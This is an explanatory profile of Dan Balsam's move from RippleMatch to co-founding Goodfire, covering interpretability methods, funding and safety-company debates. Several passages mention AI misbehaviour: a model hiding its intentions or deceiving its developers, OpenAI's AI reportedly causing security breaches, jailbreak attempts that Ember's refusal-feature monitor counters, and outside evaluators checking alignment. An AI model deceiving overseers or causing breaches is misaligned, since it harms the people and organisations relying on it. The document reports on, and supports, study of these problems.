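# Dan Balsam: from founding engineer at RippleMatch to CTO of Goodfire

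## Who Dan Balsam is and what he did at RippleMatch

Dan Balsam is a software engineer and the co-founder and chief technology officer of Goodfire, a San Francisco company that studies how AI models work internally. Goodfire is one of the more prominent companies in this field. It raised $150 million at a $1.25 billion valuation in February 2026, according to its *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*.

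Balsam had no research career in the field before he helped start Goodfire. Tom McGrath, his co-founder and the company's chief scientist, took a more usual route, earning a doctorate in applied mathematics and statistics and then spending four years at the AI laboratory DeepMind. Balsam came from startups, where he built products and engineering teams. His last job before Goodfire was at RippleMatch, whose software matches students with employers. There he tried to build on large language models (the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT) and found that he could not tell what they were doing.

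He told this story in August 2024 on The Cognitive Revolution, an AI podcast. Its host, Nathan Labenz, disclosed on air that he had made a very small investment in Goodfire. The interview is the fullest account of Balsam's early career, and he gave it himself while launching a company.

### A few terms

A neural network is a very long calculation. A language model converts text into numbers and transforms them through many layers of arithmetic, the last of which predicts the next word or piece of a word. Training sets the constants in that arithmetic automatically, so no programmer wrote down what each step is for. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers examine a network's internal parts to learn how it computes its outputs. On the same podcast, McGrath distinguished it from methods that only relate inputs to outputs and from methods that build a simpler model to stand in for the original.

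Activations are the numbers a model computes internally while it processes an input. In the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, each position in the text carries 4,096 of them from one layer to the next. Balsam compares this stream of numbers to a computer's working memory. In his analogy, each layer runs some code and updates a few global variables that later layers can read.

A feature is a pattern in those activations that corresponds to a recognisable concept. The pattern usually spreads over many numbers, because any single number tends to respond to several unrelated things. McGrath gives the example of a unit in a vision model that fires for both car wheels and cats' ears.

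A probe is a simple classifier that detects a property from a model's activations. To build one for angry customer messages, for example, an engineer labels a few thousand messages as angry or not, runs them through the model, and records the activations *h* for each. The engineer then fits weights *w* and a constant *b* so that *w·h + b* is positive for the angry messages and negative for the rest. The model itself doesn't change. Balsam said in *Thinking in Silico*, a 2026 episode of The Cognitive Revolution, that guardrails built on probes are already standard practice at the leading AI laboratories.

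### Founding engineer, not founder

Balsam was the founding engineer of RippleMatch, though people often describe him as a co-founder. At a startup, a founding engineer is one of the first engineers hired, who builds the product and the team but is not necessarily a founder.

Deng (2024), in Goodfire's launch announcement, *Goodfire raises $7M seed*, gave him that title and added that he led RippleMatch's core platform and machine learning teams. *Goodfire*, a profile on the site of South Park Commons, a technologists' community that invested in the company, lists him as "Founding Engineer and Head of AI". He presumably held the second title in his later years there, though the profile dates neither. Menlo Ventures' *Leading Goodfire’s $50M Series A to Interpret How AI Models Think* (2025) also describes him as the "former head of AI" of Eric Ho, who co-founded RippleMatch and is now Goodfire's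 chief executive. On the podcast, Balsam called himself a "serial early employee at startups" and credited Ho with founding RippleMatch.

One source of the confusion over whether Balsam co-founded RippleMatch is Mehta (2025), *Goodfire*, a company profile for Contrary Research, which says that Ho and Balsam worked together at RippleMatch, "a venture they formed in 2016". The same sentence calls Balsam the founding engineer, so Mehta may have meant only that he was there early. It also calls Ho the chief executive, which does not fit the other accounts. Chesley (2025), in *Announcing Our Investment in Goodfire*, written for Work-Bench, a venture firm that backed both companies, describes Ho as RippleMatch's co-founder and chief technology officer and says that he met Balsam there, which suggests that Balsam was not a co-founder.

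Andrew Myers and Eric Ho founded RippleMatch at Yale University under the name Ripple Recruiting. The student newspaper, Yale Daily News, and the company's own press release both identified them as co-founders when the startup raised its first $700,000. Myers had left Yale before his final year to work on the company, and Ho had turned down a job at Facebook. Myers was the chief executive, according to From Day One's *Andrew Myers*, an undated speaker profile.

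None of these accounts gives the date Balsam joined RippleMatch. The company's launch date is also slightly uncertain, since Merion West, an online magazine, put it in 2015 and Mehta put it in 2016. Balsam's title of founding engineer suggests he arrived early, as does his remark that he "helped build that team from the ground up". But he also said he had been an early employee at startups for most of his career, "most recently" at RippleMatch, which would be an odd description if he had worked there from 2016 until he left in 2023 and spent little time anywhere else. This is thin evidence, and it makes a somewhat later start only a bit more likely.

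Balsam has said that he studied neuroscience before he became an engineer. No reliable published source names his university or his employers before RippleMatch.

### What RippleMatch does

Ripple Recruiting began with a complaint about how large firms hire at elite universities. Myers told the Yale Daily News that a single consulting-firm information session on campus could easily cost more than $50,000, which shut out startups, mid-sized companies and nonprofits. Ripple's first product turned students' answers to a questionnaire about their experience, achievements and career preferences into profiles, and employers could contact the students directly. The team also sent employers "scouting reports", short write-ups of students who looked like a good fit. At that point about 10 percent of Ivy League students and 40 employers used it, and Myers planned to double the staff to 12.

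Six years in, RippleMatch had just hired its 115th employee and had connected more than 175,000 candidates with employers for interviews, according to Colorado Academy, Myers's old school. In a late-2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with people who work on AI risk, Eric Ho wrote that the company had raised about $80 million and had millions of users, with roughly 10% of the Fortune 500 as customers. These are a co-founder's figures, but Deng's announcement also mentions millions of active users, and Menlo Ventures credits Ho with taking the business past $10 million in annual recurring revenue. Balsam's teams ran the platform at this scale, so a flaw in how it ranked people could have affected a large number of first jobs.

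### Language models and the bias problem

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Balsam says he was abruptly "shaken awake" by the pace of progress around that time, and that he led RippleMatch's work to build generative AI (models that produce text or other content) into its product. Mehta credits him as the first person to integrate AI of any kind into RippleMatch's products. Balsam's narrower claim is more likely to be accurate, because the company already had a machine learning team.

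He concluded from the work that the technology was going to change RippleMatch's business profoundly, and that its opacity made it hard to engineer with. When ordinary software misbehaves, a programmer can step through the code to the line at fault, which isn't possible with a language model. Balsam told The Cognitive Revolution that the company cared a lot about bias, which made it "basically impossible" to use large language models in certain applications where it could not guarantee that they were unbiased. He did not list the applications, but ranking or rejecting candidates is the obvious one. Another is automating a recruiter's phone screen, which Ho wrote in his post would probably need a high degree of interpretability, "especially with respect to bias".

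It is worth working through why, since the argument is easy to nod along to and neither man spelled it out.

Suppose an employer has a language model score a thousand applications, and a recruiter looks only at the top fifty. The employer needs to know what affects the scores. If an applicant's sex or ethnicity does, that is bias. Even when an application doesn't state either one, the model can respond to clues to them, such as a first name, a sports team, a scholarship or a student society. The employer also needs to know that what holds for this year's applicants will hold for next year's.

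The natural way to test the outputs is to change the name on a real résumé from a man's to a woman's, leave everything else alone, and see whether the score changes enough to move the applicant across the cut-off. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of finding no failures in 3,000 randomly chosen résumés is (1 − *p*)^3000, which falls to 5% only when *p* reaches about one in a thousand. So a test with no failures is still compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a failure for one applicant in every thousand, or about a thousand people on a platform with a million applicants.

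One could live with that number; plenty of engineering runs on worse. The trouble is what it rests on. The bound applies only if future applicants resemble the ones in the test, and a new employer, a new country or a new fashion in résumé writing breaks that assumption without any warning. It also covers only the change the tester thought to make. Swapping names tests for names. If there are twenty cues in a résumé that hint at someone's background, each of them present or absent, they can combine in 2^20 ways, a little over a million, and some of them have no clean swap at all. (What is the neutral equivalent of having attended a women's college?)

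An employer should check whether the model shortlists men and women at the same rate, but this comparison doesn't fix the test's problems. Equal rates can hide two errors that cancel out, such as a penalty for women who apply for engineering jobs and a bonus for women who apply for marketing jobs, and unequal rates may reflect a real difference in who applied. Asking the model for its reasons doesn't help much either, because it will give a plausible explanation that may not describe the calculation that produced the score.

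Access to the model's internals would help here. An engineer could look for the features that track an applicant's sex, remove them from the activations while the model runs, and see whether the ranking changes. Removing them is necessary because a probe that detects sex in the activations shows only that the information is there. Any model that can interpret the phrase "captain of the women's football team" will contain that information, and a fair ranker may well represent it without using it. If removing the features changes the ranking, the model was using them, and the engineer has learned about a mechanism that may apply to thousands of résumés nobody thought to test.

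Even so, the argument only partly supports the word "guarantee". Engineers can examine a model's activations only on the inputs they run, so some of the sampling problem remains. They also have to find all the relevant features, and McGrath, who is not a sceptic, conceded in the same interview that some concepts inside models will probably be very hard to interpret. Overlooking a single pattern that stands in for ethnicity would be enough to spoil the result. Interpretability would give an employer a different and quite valuable kind of evidence about a ranking model, in addition to output tests. But the methods of 2024, at least, would not have given RippleMatch the assurance that Balsam said it lacked.

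Looking inside a language model can't settle what should count as bias. It could reveal that the model gives extra weight to a famous university, but somebody would still have to decide whether to remove that weight. According to From Day One, Myers founded RippleMatch to stop top employers from hiring only at prestigious schools, so the extra weight would undo the product's purpose, yet many employers would call it good judgement.

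Employers, meanwhile, have kept buying automated screening. JobGet, a hiring platform for hourly workers, acquired RippleMatch in May 2026. JobGet (2026) listed AI-driven candidate matching and automated résumé screening among what it was acquiring, but didn't say what kind of model does the screening or how anyone checks it for bias.

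## Leaving recruiting software and founding Goodfire

Balsam began reading AI research to understand the models he was trying to use at RippleMatch, and came to worry much more about the risk from AI than about biased rankings. He told The Cognitive Revolution that he "very quickly" decided nothing was worth working on except reducing that risk. Ho reached the same conclusion at about the same time, and the two resigned within a week of each other in 2023.

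Balsam then took time off work to catch up on the research, according to Mehta. He had assumed, as he thinks most people do, that large models were too complicated for anyone to understand. An argument about compression changed his mind. Training pushes a model to predict its data accurately, while regularisation (a penalty on needless complexity) pushes it to stay simple. A model can do both by learning the patterns behind the data instead of memorising examples. Balsam reasoned that if models do this, it would be surprising if nobody could uncover the structure they had learned.

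The first half of this is fairly uncontroversial, but the second is more speculative, because a structure can be efficient for a network and still make no sense to a person.

Balsam advises engineers who want to make the same move to expect a lot of studying, particularly if they don't know how transformers (the design behind today's language models) work. He recommends reading the papers and then sending questions to the researchers, who he found often reply enthusiastically. His own career is decent evidence that this route works, though he had also studied neuroscience and led a machine learning team.

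### McGrath's document and Ho's list

Tom McGrath had been in the field much longer. In 2016, as a doctoral student, he began to suspect that AI "could be pretty big", and he moved from applied mathematics towards machine learning. He joined DeepMind's safety team in 2019 and took up interpretability there. Deng says he founded the laboratory's mechanistic interpretability team, while Mehta says he co-founded it. Mehta also says he left Google, DeepMind's parent, in March 2024, but McGrath gives the year as 2023, which is probably right.

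He left without a plan and spent some time at South Park Commons. He was bothered by the question of what interpretability was good for, and decided the best way to find out was to start a company. He wrote up the idea in a document. Meanwhile, Balsam and Ho were talking to people in the field about a very similar idea, and somebody put them in touch with him.

Ho considered other businesses before settling on interpretability. According to Mehta, Balsam approached Ho about startups as a way to expand AI research, and Ho then wrote a public post. *Some for-profit AI alignment org ideas* (Ho, 2023), published on 14 December, listed eleven possible businesses, including software for testing language models, security agents for people's devices and a data-labelling service staffed by experts. Interpretability software was tenth on the list. Ho thought it was "quite early" for such a product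 and expected to sell it as downloadable software, probably open source, with paid support. He planned to start an organisation in the new year and invited anyone interested to get in touch.

The three founded Goodfire in June 2024, according to Mehta. Ho became chief executive, McGrath chief scientist, and Balsam chief technology officer, responsible for the engineering that the research depends on. AI Engineer's *AI interpretability and model research tools*, an undated profile written after Goodfire released its Silico research tool in 2026, still lists them in those posts.

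### The argument for a company

Most people who wanted to work on AI safety in 2023 looked to nonprofits, universities or the large laboratories. Ho argued that companies could draw on different money and different people, though he didn't think they were inherently better. Donations limit how fast a nonprofit can grow, while a company with venture capital can grow much faster, and some engineers would join a startup but not a charity. He also expected a large market. Judging by finance and cybersecurity, he guessed that businesses would eventually spend a mid-to-high single-digit percentage of their AI budgets on risk and compliance.

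Ho accepted that many of these startups would have to begin with short-term problems, such as a customer's unreliable chatbot, but he believed that solving them would put a company in a position to work on long-term risks. This claim matters most for safety, but the only mechanism he gave for it was that the company would be in business when the risks arrived. The link is weak for some of his ideas but stronger for interpretability, because a method that explains why a model gave a customer rude answers might also help explain why a more powerful one deceived its developers.

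Balsam gave two reasons of his own when Goodfire launched in August 2024, and the first was the cost of computing. Much of the team's work then relied on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small separate networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as a few active features from a very large set. Before training an SAE, engineers run the language model on a lot of text and collect its activations. McGrath said running the language model was by far the most expensive part, so the team stored the activations on disk and reused them to try many SAEs.

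At two bytes per number, the 4,096 activations at each position in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 take up about 8 kilobytes per layer. Storing them for a billion positions would take roughly 8 terabytes for one layer and 260 terabytes for all 32. The 70-billion-parameter version would need more than a petabyte. Balsam wanted to go on to Llama's 405-billion-parameter model, and he said the first funding round was so large because of computing costs.

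His second reason was that customers would provide a check on the research, since people who pay for a tool have presumably found it useful. McGrath made a similar point about methods that make "a cool paper" but don't work very well when someone tries to use them.

Goodfire is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter also commits it to a stated public purpose. Balsam said the founders chose this form to keep the company focused on reducing AI risk. Ho's earlier reasoning was more pragmatic. A month before his post, OpenAI's nonprofit board had dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and taken him back within days. Ho thought stronger safety-minded governance might be preferable in principle, but that an unusual structure would make it hard to raise money after Altman's dismissal and return. He also saw little benefit in such a structure for organisations that "do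 not pose much catastrophic risk themselves".

Being a public benefit corporation gives a company's mission modest protection. In Delaware, where most American venture-backed companies incorporate, directors of these corporations must balance shareholders' returns against the public purpose and the interests of the people the company materially affects. The law therefore protects directors who put the mission ahead of money, but little forces them to do so, because only shareholders who together hold at least 2% of the shares can sue to enforce the balance.

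### The argument against

Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and he had weighed the same choice for his own organisation. His reply to *Some for-profit AI alignment org ideas* on the discussion site LessWrong describes how a well-meaning company goes wrong after its founders build a product to pay for safety research. Whenever the two compete for staff, the company favours the product because it has to survive. Investors, status and growth all push it towards profit, and these incentives are much more tangible than any for safety.

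He also imagined a company that wants to test the most advanced models because those are the riskiest. It finds that only a few organisations make them, while many businesses would pay well for tests of ordinary models, so it gradually shifts to serving those businesses. Hobbhahn worried that each decision would be easy to justify at the time. By the time the founders notice, some of their investors have backed the company for its product and some of their employees only want to ship it. He still thought profitable safety work was possible, but hard.

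*Should you start a for-profit AI safety org*, a post by someone who gives career advice in AI safety, is harsher on for-profits. It argues that nonprofits also have skewed incentives, since they have to please donors, but that donors usually want to improve the world, while customers mostly want to solve their own immediate problem. It recommends trying a nonprofit first and considering a company if the few large funders say no. In the comments, a critic of for-profits guessed that the typical AI safety company slightly raises the odds of catastrophe, whereas the typical nonprofit achieves nothing.

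Ho had already conceded that any venture-backed company has a relatively low chance of success, which makes the incentive problem worse. If most such companies fail, nearly all the good they do has to come from the few that grow large, which are the ones that have proved best at selling.

Customers may well pay for capability rather than safety. Ho admitted in the post that it is hard to advance safety without also making AI more capable or easier to deploy, and he preferred advancing both to advancing capability alone. In its launch announcement, Goodfire promised to help mitigate catastrophic risks and also told developers that its methods could spare them expensive retraining. A developer might buy the product to avoid retraining without ever thinking about catastrophic risks.

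Ho mostly agreed with Hobbhahn, saying that the business model has to fit the mission and that culture and investors matter a lot. His post had already recommended choosing a business that earns its income from the safety work itself, which would at least avoid the split between product and research in Hobbhahn's first example. Another reader pointed out that safety researchers would do better work without worrying about profit only if somebody else paid them, and that funding was scarce.

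Others have defended Balsam's point about paying customers better than the founders have. Dave Orr, who has worked with nonprofits and their funders as well as in private companies, wrote that nonprofits can easily end up doing work that has no effect, because impact is hard to measure and funding comes once a year, whereas a business quickly finds out whether anyone wants what it makes. *Why AI Safety should be for-profit* quotes him approvingly. Someone replied to Orr at the time that customers report whether a product helps them, which is different from whether it makes AI safer.

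Each is right about a different kind of product. A test for dangerous behaviour does no good if no laboratory adopts it, so sales of such tests do measure something relevant to safety. A customer can tell whether an interpretability tool found the bug in a chatbot, but not whether it would miss a model that was hiding its intentions, since a miss looks the same as a clean result. Even BlueDot, which trains people for AI safety work and favours more startups, concedes in *AI Safety Needs Startups* that markets are "terrible at pricing safety".

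### Three funding rounds and an offer from OpenAI

Ho was right about venture money, and Goodfire raised $207 million in under eighteen months. Lightspeed Venture Partners led a $7 million seed round, announced in August 2024. Menlo Ventures led the next round, of $50 million, according to Goodfire's *Announcing our $50M Series A* (2025). B Capital led the $150 million round of 5 February 2026, which valued Goodfire at $1.25 billion and included Salesforce and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, according to SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026). With this funding, Balsam also got the scale he wanted, and later that February Goodfire's engineers published an account of collecting activations from a model with a trillion parameters.

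There is less evidence about paying customers, since a funding round reflects what investors expect, not what users have bought. Mehta reported the 2025 prices of Ember, Goodfire's first product. Access to the larger of its two models cost $1.90 per million tokens (pieces of text), and each organisation could process at most 50,000 tokens a minute. A customer running continuously at that limit for a year would have paid about $50,000. A thousand such customers would have brought in only about $50 million a year, so the valuation must have rested on larger contracts or on hopes for later products. Mehta also lists Apollo Research, Hobbhahn's organisation, as an early partner, so it worked with a safety company despite his doubts about them.

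In the autumn of 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* described several conversations about an acquisition between OpenAI's leaders, including Altman, and Goodfire, whose investors include OpenAI's rival Anthropic. The price would have been at least four times Goodfire's valuation in February. OpenAI's staff had spent the summer trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. Seyfferth (2026) covered the report on 16 November in *OpenAI erwog laut Bericht den Kauf von Goodfire*.

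Altman was particularly interested in Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher who advised Goodfire at its launch and now works there, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. In October, Cammarata had argued in a 26,000-word post that neural networks may be much easier to understand than researchers believed. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center replied that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

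Goodfire turned OpenAI down because its people thought they could be more valuable some other way, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary that relays The Information's reporting. If this second-hand explanation is accurate, it is weak evidence against the simplest version of the critics' case, in which investors' interests determine every large decision. The evidence is weak because founders who expect their company to be worth $20 billion would also refuse $5 billion, and they too would probably talk about the mission.

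OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, lists Goodfire as one of four outside groups that would examine OpenAI's models from the inside, along with Apollo Research, METR and Transluce. This arrangement may have come out of the earlier talks, which had covered a partnership as well as a purchase. Goodfire's interpretability researchers will work within OpenAI, using Goodfire's own platform to monitor and debug training runs and to check the models' alignment.

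This answers one of Hobbhahn's worries, because Goodfire has not limited itself to customers with ordinary models, but it raises another about who gets to see the results. Apollo is sending six people for four months and will publish two reports. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work is essential. Goodfire has said it will publish findings as the collaboration goes on, but under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, its primary audience is OpenAI's researchers. He thought it looked "a lot like Goodfire doing contract work for OpenAI", though he was glad OpenAI was getting the help.

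Altman had pledged in September to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. The restrictions may matter less for Goodfire than for the other three, because its researchers can make a training run safer by telling OpenAI's engineers what they find, whereas an auditor's work depends on what outsiders are allowed to learn.

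## Reading and steering models: what he has built and argued as CTO

When Goodfire launched in 2024, Balsam thought researchers had enough evidence to presume that they could understand AI models, and should start looking for what they could find. He told The Cognitive Revolution that they had presumed the opposite for too long. His reason was the compression argument that had first changed his mind: if training favours patterns over memorised examples, models should contain patterns that researchers can find.

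In support of the argument, McGrath said that developers usually train a large model on each piece of text only once, so it has few chances to memorise. But he also said that models seem to learn facts that appear in training only once or twice, and that nobody could explain how. Models clearly still memorise, and some of what they contain may be a very long list of facts with little pattern.

Compression also means that extracting the structure takes a lot of compute. Balsam described an SAE as a way of unzipping the model, and the unzipped version is enormous. McGrath thought an SAE with 12 billion parameters would be reasonable for a model with 8 billion, and it would cover only one point in one layer. Each layer has two main components. Attention moves information between words, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes the information at each word and contains the model's neurons.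 It would take 96 SAEs to cover both components, and the running total they feed into, at every layer.

### How Goodfire made a model adjustable

Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, published in September 2024, describes how Balsam and his colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder to read layer 19 of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. They ran a public collection of chatbot conversations through the model and recorded its activations. They then shuffled the activations, so that the autoencoder wouldn't train on a run of neighbouring words from the same conversation, and saved them to disk.

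Saving the activations let the team repeat experiments with much less compute. If running the language model over the text takes *C* units of compute and training one SAE takes *s*, repeating the whole process for *N* SAEs takes *N*(*C* + *s*). Saving the activations reduces that to *C* + *Ns*, plus storage. With *C* = 9 and *s* = 1, a hundred trials take 109 units instead of 1,000. (The ratio is invented, but the language model does account for most of the compute.) The team needed the repeats because, according to Balsam, tiny differences in an SAE's starting conditions sometimes led to quite different results. McGrath said that once engineers have settled on a recipe and want an SAE for every layer, it may be better to feed the activations directly into training without saving them to disk.

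The SAE itself is simple. Given activations *x*, it computes features *f* = ReLU(*Vx* + *c*), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. It then rebuilds the activations as *x̂* = *Wf* + *b*. Training adjusts *V*, *W*, *c* and *b* to minimise

|*x* − *x̂*|² + β × (the sum of the features in *f*).

The first term penalises an inaccurate copy and the second penalises feature activity, so most features stay at zero for any given word. Engineers choose β to balance the two.

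The features come without names, so for each one the team collected passages that activated it, some strongly and some weakly, and asked Anthropic's model Claude what they had in common. They scored each label by testing whether a model could use it to tell a passage that activated the feature from one that didn't. This method often failed to label the most influential features well. Many of these activate on punctuation or formatting marks, and Claude tended to describe the mark and miss the information that Llama had stored there.

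The last step was to serve the model, and Balsam wanted each user to be able to turn any feature up or down. This is a much harder engineering problem than permanently building a single edit into a model, as Anthropic probably did for Golden Gate Claude, a 2024 demonstration that constantly brought up the bridge. When a user raises a feature by *d*, the system adds *d* times that feature's column of *W* to the activations, and the remaining layers run on the result.

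The system also keeps *x* − *x̂*, the part of the activations that the SAE failed to copy. McGrath said that a model running on the SAE's copy alone recovers around 95% of its performance, and that the missing few percent could be the difference between a $1 million model and a $10 million one.

### Ember

Ember was the first product of this work. Goodfire announced it on 23 December 2024, with Balsam as first author of the announcement. It gave developers online access to two Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and to the models' features. Developers could search for features, edit them and save the result as a new variant of the model, according to Goodfire's *Quickstart*.

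In one demonstration, Goodfire set Ember to detect attempts to talk the model out of its safety rules and to turn up the model's refusal feature when it found one. In another, Goodfire used just three features to classify the sentiment of financial text with 75% accuracy. That accuracy is modest, and hard to judge without knowing how well simple guessing would do.

A test in Goodfire's *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* shows the appeal of steering and its main problem. The team asked the model about the Andromeda galaxy while turning up a feature for talking like a pirate. At a strength of 0.4, a little pirate speech appeared, and at about 0.5 the style changed completely. At 0.6 most of the facts were still right, though the galaxy's size was wrong. At 1 many facts were wrong, and the model began giving astronomical figures in knots. By 1.4 every factual claim was false, yet the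 language model grading the answers for coherence and pirate style still gave high marks. Goodfire wrote that it didn't know how steering damaged the model's recall of facts.

Goodfire no longer offers Ember, having deprecated its API and demonstration interface in February 2026. The SAEs behind Ember are still available because Goodfire released them openly in January 2025, in *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*. Neuronpedia, a public site for exploring features, added support for the 70B model's SAE, including steering.

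### Why steering breaks models

Balsam had lowered his claims for SAEs by 2025. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Mechanistic Interpretability*, he called an SAE "a window into the model" that shows only some things, and said Goodfire didn't believe it had solved interpretability. McGrath said in the same interview that he couldn't yet productively spend a million dollars on training a single SAE or similar tool.

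By 2026 Balsam had a more specific complaint about SAEs, which treat each feature as a separate direction in the space of activations, with a single number for how strongly it is present. He told The Cognitive Revolution that later parts of a model can still read off a feature with simple linear arithmetic. But he now thinks that related features lie together on manifolds, curved shapes such as circles, and that the shape determines what the model can do with them. If a model stores the days of the week on a circle, it can get from any day to the next with the same rotation and doesn't need seven separate rules.

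This would explain why steering goes wrong. If the seven days are equally spaced around a circle of radius 1, neighbours are 360/7 ≈ 51.4 degrees apart. Monday and Friday are three steps apart through the weekend, or 154.3 degrees. Ordinary steering from Monday to Friday adds part or all of the difference between their activations, which moves the model's activations along the straight line between them. The midpoint of that line is cos(154.3°/2) ≈ 0.22 from the centre, where there is no day.

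The nearest days to this midpoint are Saturday and Sunday, each about 0.81 away. Wednesday, which most people would call halfway between Monday and Friday, is the farthest, on the opposite side of the circle. Adding twice the difference is worse, because it sends the activations past Friday to a point 2.93 from the centre, almost three times as far out as any real day. Following the circle forwards from Monday would move the activations through Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday, which all have a meaning in the model.

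Balsam thinks this is why Ember users kept finding a "sweet spot", with no effect below it and gibberish above it. It's a good explanation, but it may not apply everywhere. Nobody has shown that pirate speech lies on a circle, and a large enough push would probably damage a model whatever shape its concepts had.

Balsam's evidence comes mostly from Goodfire's own experiments. The company had long struggled to steer models that generate proteins, and he said that following the manifold let it control properties such as the number of blades on a propeller-shaped protein. He also said that nearly every language model arranges emotions on a wheel much like one that psychologists use, and that following that wheel reliably changes the emotional tone of the answers. To look for this shape, a researcher can have a model write happy text, sad text and so on, average the activations for each emotion,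 fit a curve through the averages, and check how well it fits.

This method requires a researcher who already suspects what shape is there. Goodfire has developed block-sparse featurizers to find shapes without such a hunch. They work like SAEs but give each feature a short list of numbers instead of one. In an image model, a single rabbit feature could then represent the ears with one set of values and the face with another.

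Balsam calls steering "cheating as a solution", and better steering would still not satisfy him. His example comes from a collection of questions that language models reliably get wrong. Someone at a party has had four drinks, while everyone else has had eight, and asks whether to drive home. Models tend to say yes. A Goodfire researcher traced one model's answer to a single neuron that responded to the number of drinks, but not strongly enough. Balsam said that turning the neuron up corrected the answer without side effects.

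The experiment is good evidence that the neuron helps to cause the mistake, because changing the neuron changes the answer. It is a limited repair, because someone had to notice this mistake and search for its cause, and would have to do the same for the next one. He compares a model to an old, tangled code base. Researchers have become fairly good at working out its parts, but are much less good at putting them back together in a better way, which he thinks will require changes to training.

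### Silico

Silico, which began as an internal tool and which Goodfire launched in 2026, uses AI agents to do much of this research. A user asks a question about a model, and the agents plan experiments, run them and report the results. The user can also inspect the code and intermediate results. Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software* advertises the agent as a "model neuroscientist". Individuals can download Silico for macOS, and companies can run an enterprise version on their own infrastructure, according to Verdantix, a research firm.

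At launch a subscription cost $1,000 a month, with half off for the first two months and grants for some researchers in AI safety and the life sciences. Subscribers get credits to spend on the agents or on computing time, and can connect their own computers for the experiments at no extra charge. Balsam estimated that the credits would cover five to ten autonomous experiments a week, or about $23 to $46 each at full price. He said Goodfire wasn't making significant money at this price. The company's research engagements for large customers can cost seven figures.

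Outside users had already tried a variety of projects. Cameron Berg, an early tester, inserted concepts into models' activations and found that the models apparently couldn't detect the insertions but could often name the concept when asked. When a model in training kept starting its answers with the same token, another user restored variety by editing its weights instead of restarting the run. The AI infrastructure company Baseten used Silico to look for ways to reduce the memory that models need while generating text. Nathan Labenz, the podcast's host, described these projects from what users had shared. Other users can copy and continue a shared project, so some of this work can be checked.

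The more impressive claims rest on Goodfire's word. Balsam said that a one-day internal hackathon produced state-of-the-art classifiers for spotting biological risks in protein models, an audio model that was the best for its size, and a new type of featurizer. He also said that Goodfire removed half the parameters from several biology and robotics models without hurting their performance. He named no benchmarks or competitors for any of these, though he called the records niche. He thinks Silico's biggest advantage is research taste, because Goodfire's researchers wrote its prompts and tools by hand. He said that users agree, but this is still an impression that he hopes to find ways of measuring. Some of the difference may come from running the agents for a day or two at a time, which is expensive with any tool.

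### Can anyone understand a whole model?

The best-known evidence against SAEs came from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which in March 2025 published a test on detecting harmful intent in users' requests. An ordinary probe, trained directly on the activations, did almost perfectly, even on kinds of request it hadn't seen in training. Probes limited to a small number of SAE features did noticeably worse on the unfamiliar requests. This counted against SAEs because, if they had found the concepts the model really uses, one or a few of their features should have captured harmful intent and carried over well to new cases. The team made SAEs a lower priority.

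In December 2025 the team, led by Neel Nanda, announced a broader shift to pragmatic goals. It had largely given up trying to reverse-engineer models completely, and now aimed to choose an important safety problem, try the simplest method first, and measure progress on a concrete task.

Balsam agrees with much of this. He accepts that SAEs show only part of a model, he thinks highly of probes, and his argument for starting a company was that customers would reveal which methods worked. But he disagrees with DeepMind about what the failure means. He thinks it shows that SAEs made a bad assumption about the shape of features, which better tools can drop. He said in 2026 that the vast majority of Goodfire's research effort still goes into breaking models down into their parts. DeepMind's result can't settle that disagreement, since it tested only one family of tools. Still, a better tool would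 have to beat the ordinary probe, and the examples Balsam gave in 2026 were mostly about steering.

A more radical challenge came from inside Goodfire. SAEs became popular because individual neurons seemed too muddled to interpret. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same ones. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers, including himself, had misread the evidence. He blames the muddle in early image models on poor architecture and weak tools. When he made ordinary improvements to the architecture of one famous early model, without changing its size or training data, he found that 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret.

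For language models, he estimates that about 90% of neurons in a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen, a Chinese model, have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative responses separately. About another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023 a project he started at OpenAI had found 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. He thinks much of the apparent muddle comes from neurons that extend their original job to related ones. One that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He warns that the percentages depend on what counts as a single job, which is a serious caveat because a generous enough reader can find a theme in almost anything.

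In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested this more strictly on another Qwen model. They switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each run, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote short descriptions of what neurons do, and another model used the descriptions to predict whether a neuron would fire in a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. Tigges and colleagues also concede that some neurons have unrelated functions.

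Random text is a fairly easy test of a neuron's description. Suppose a neuron fires in one passage in a thousand, and its description wrongly predicts firing in 5% of the others. Anyone using the description to find such passages would get about 50 false alarms for every real case.

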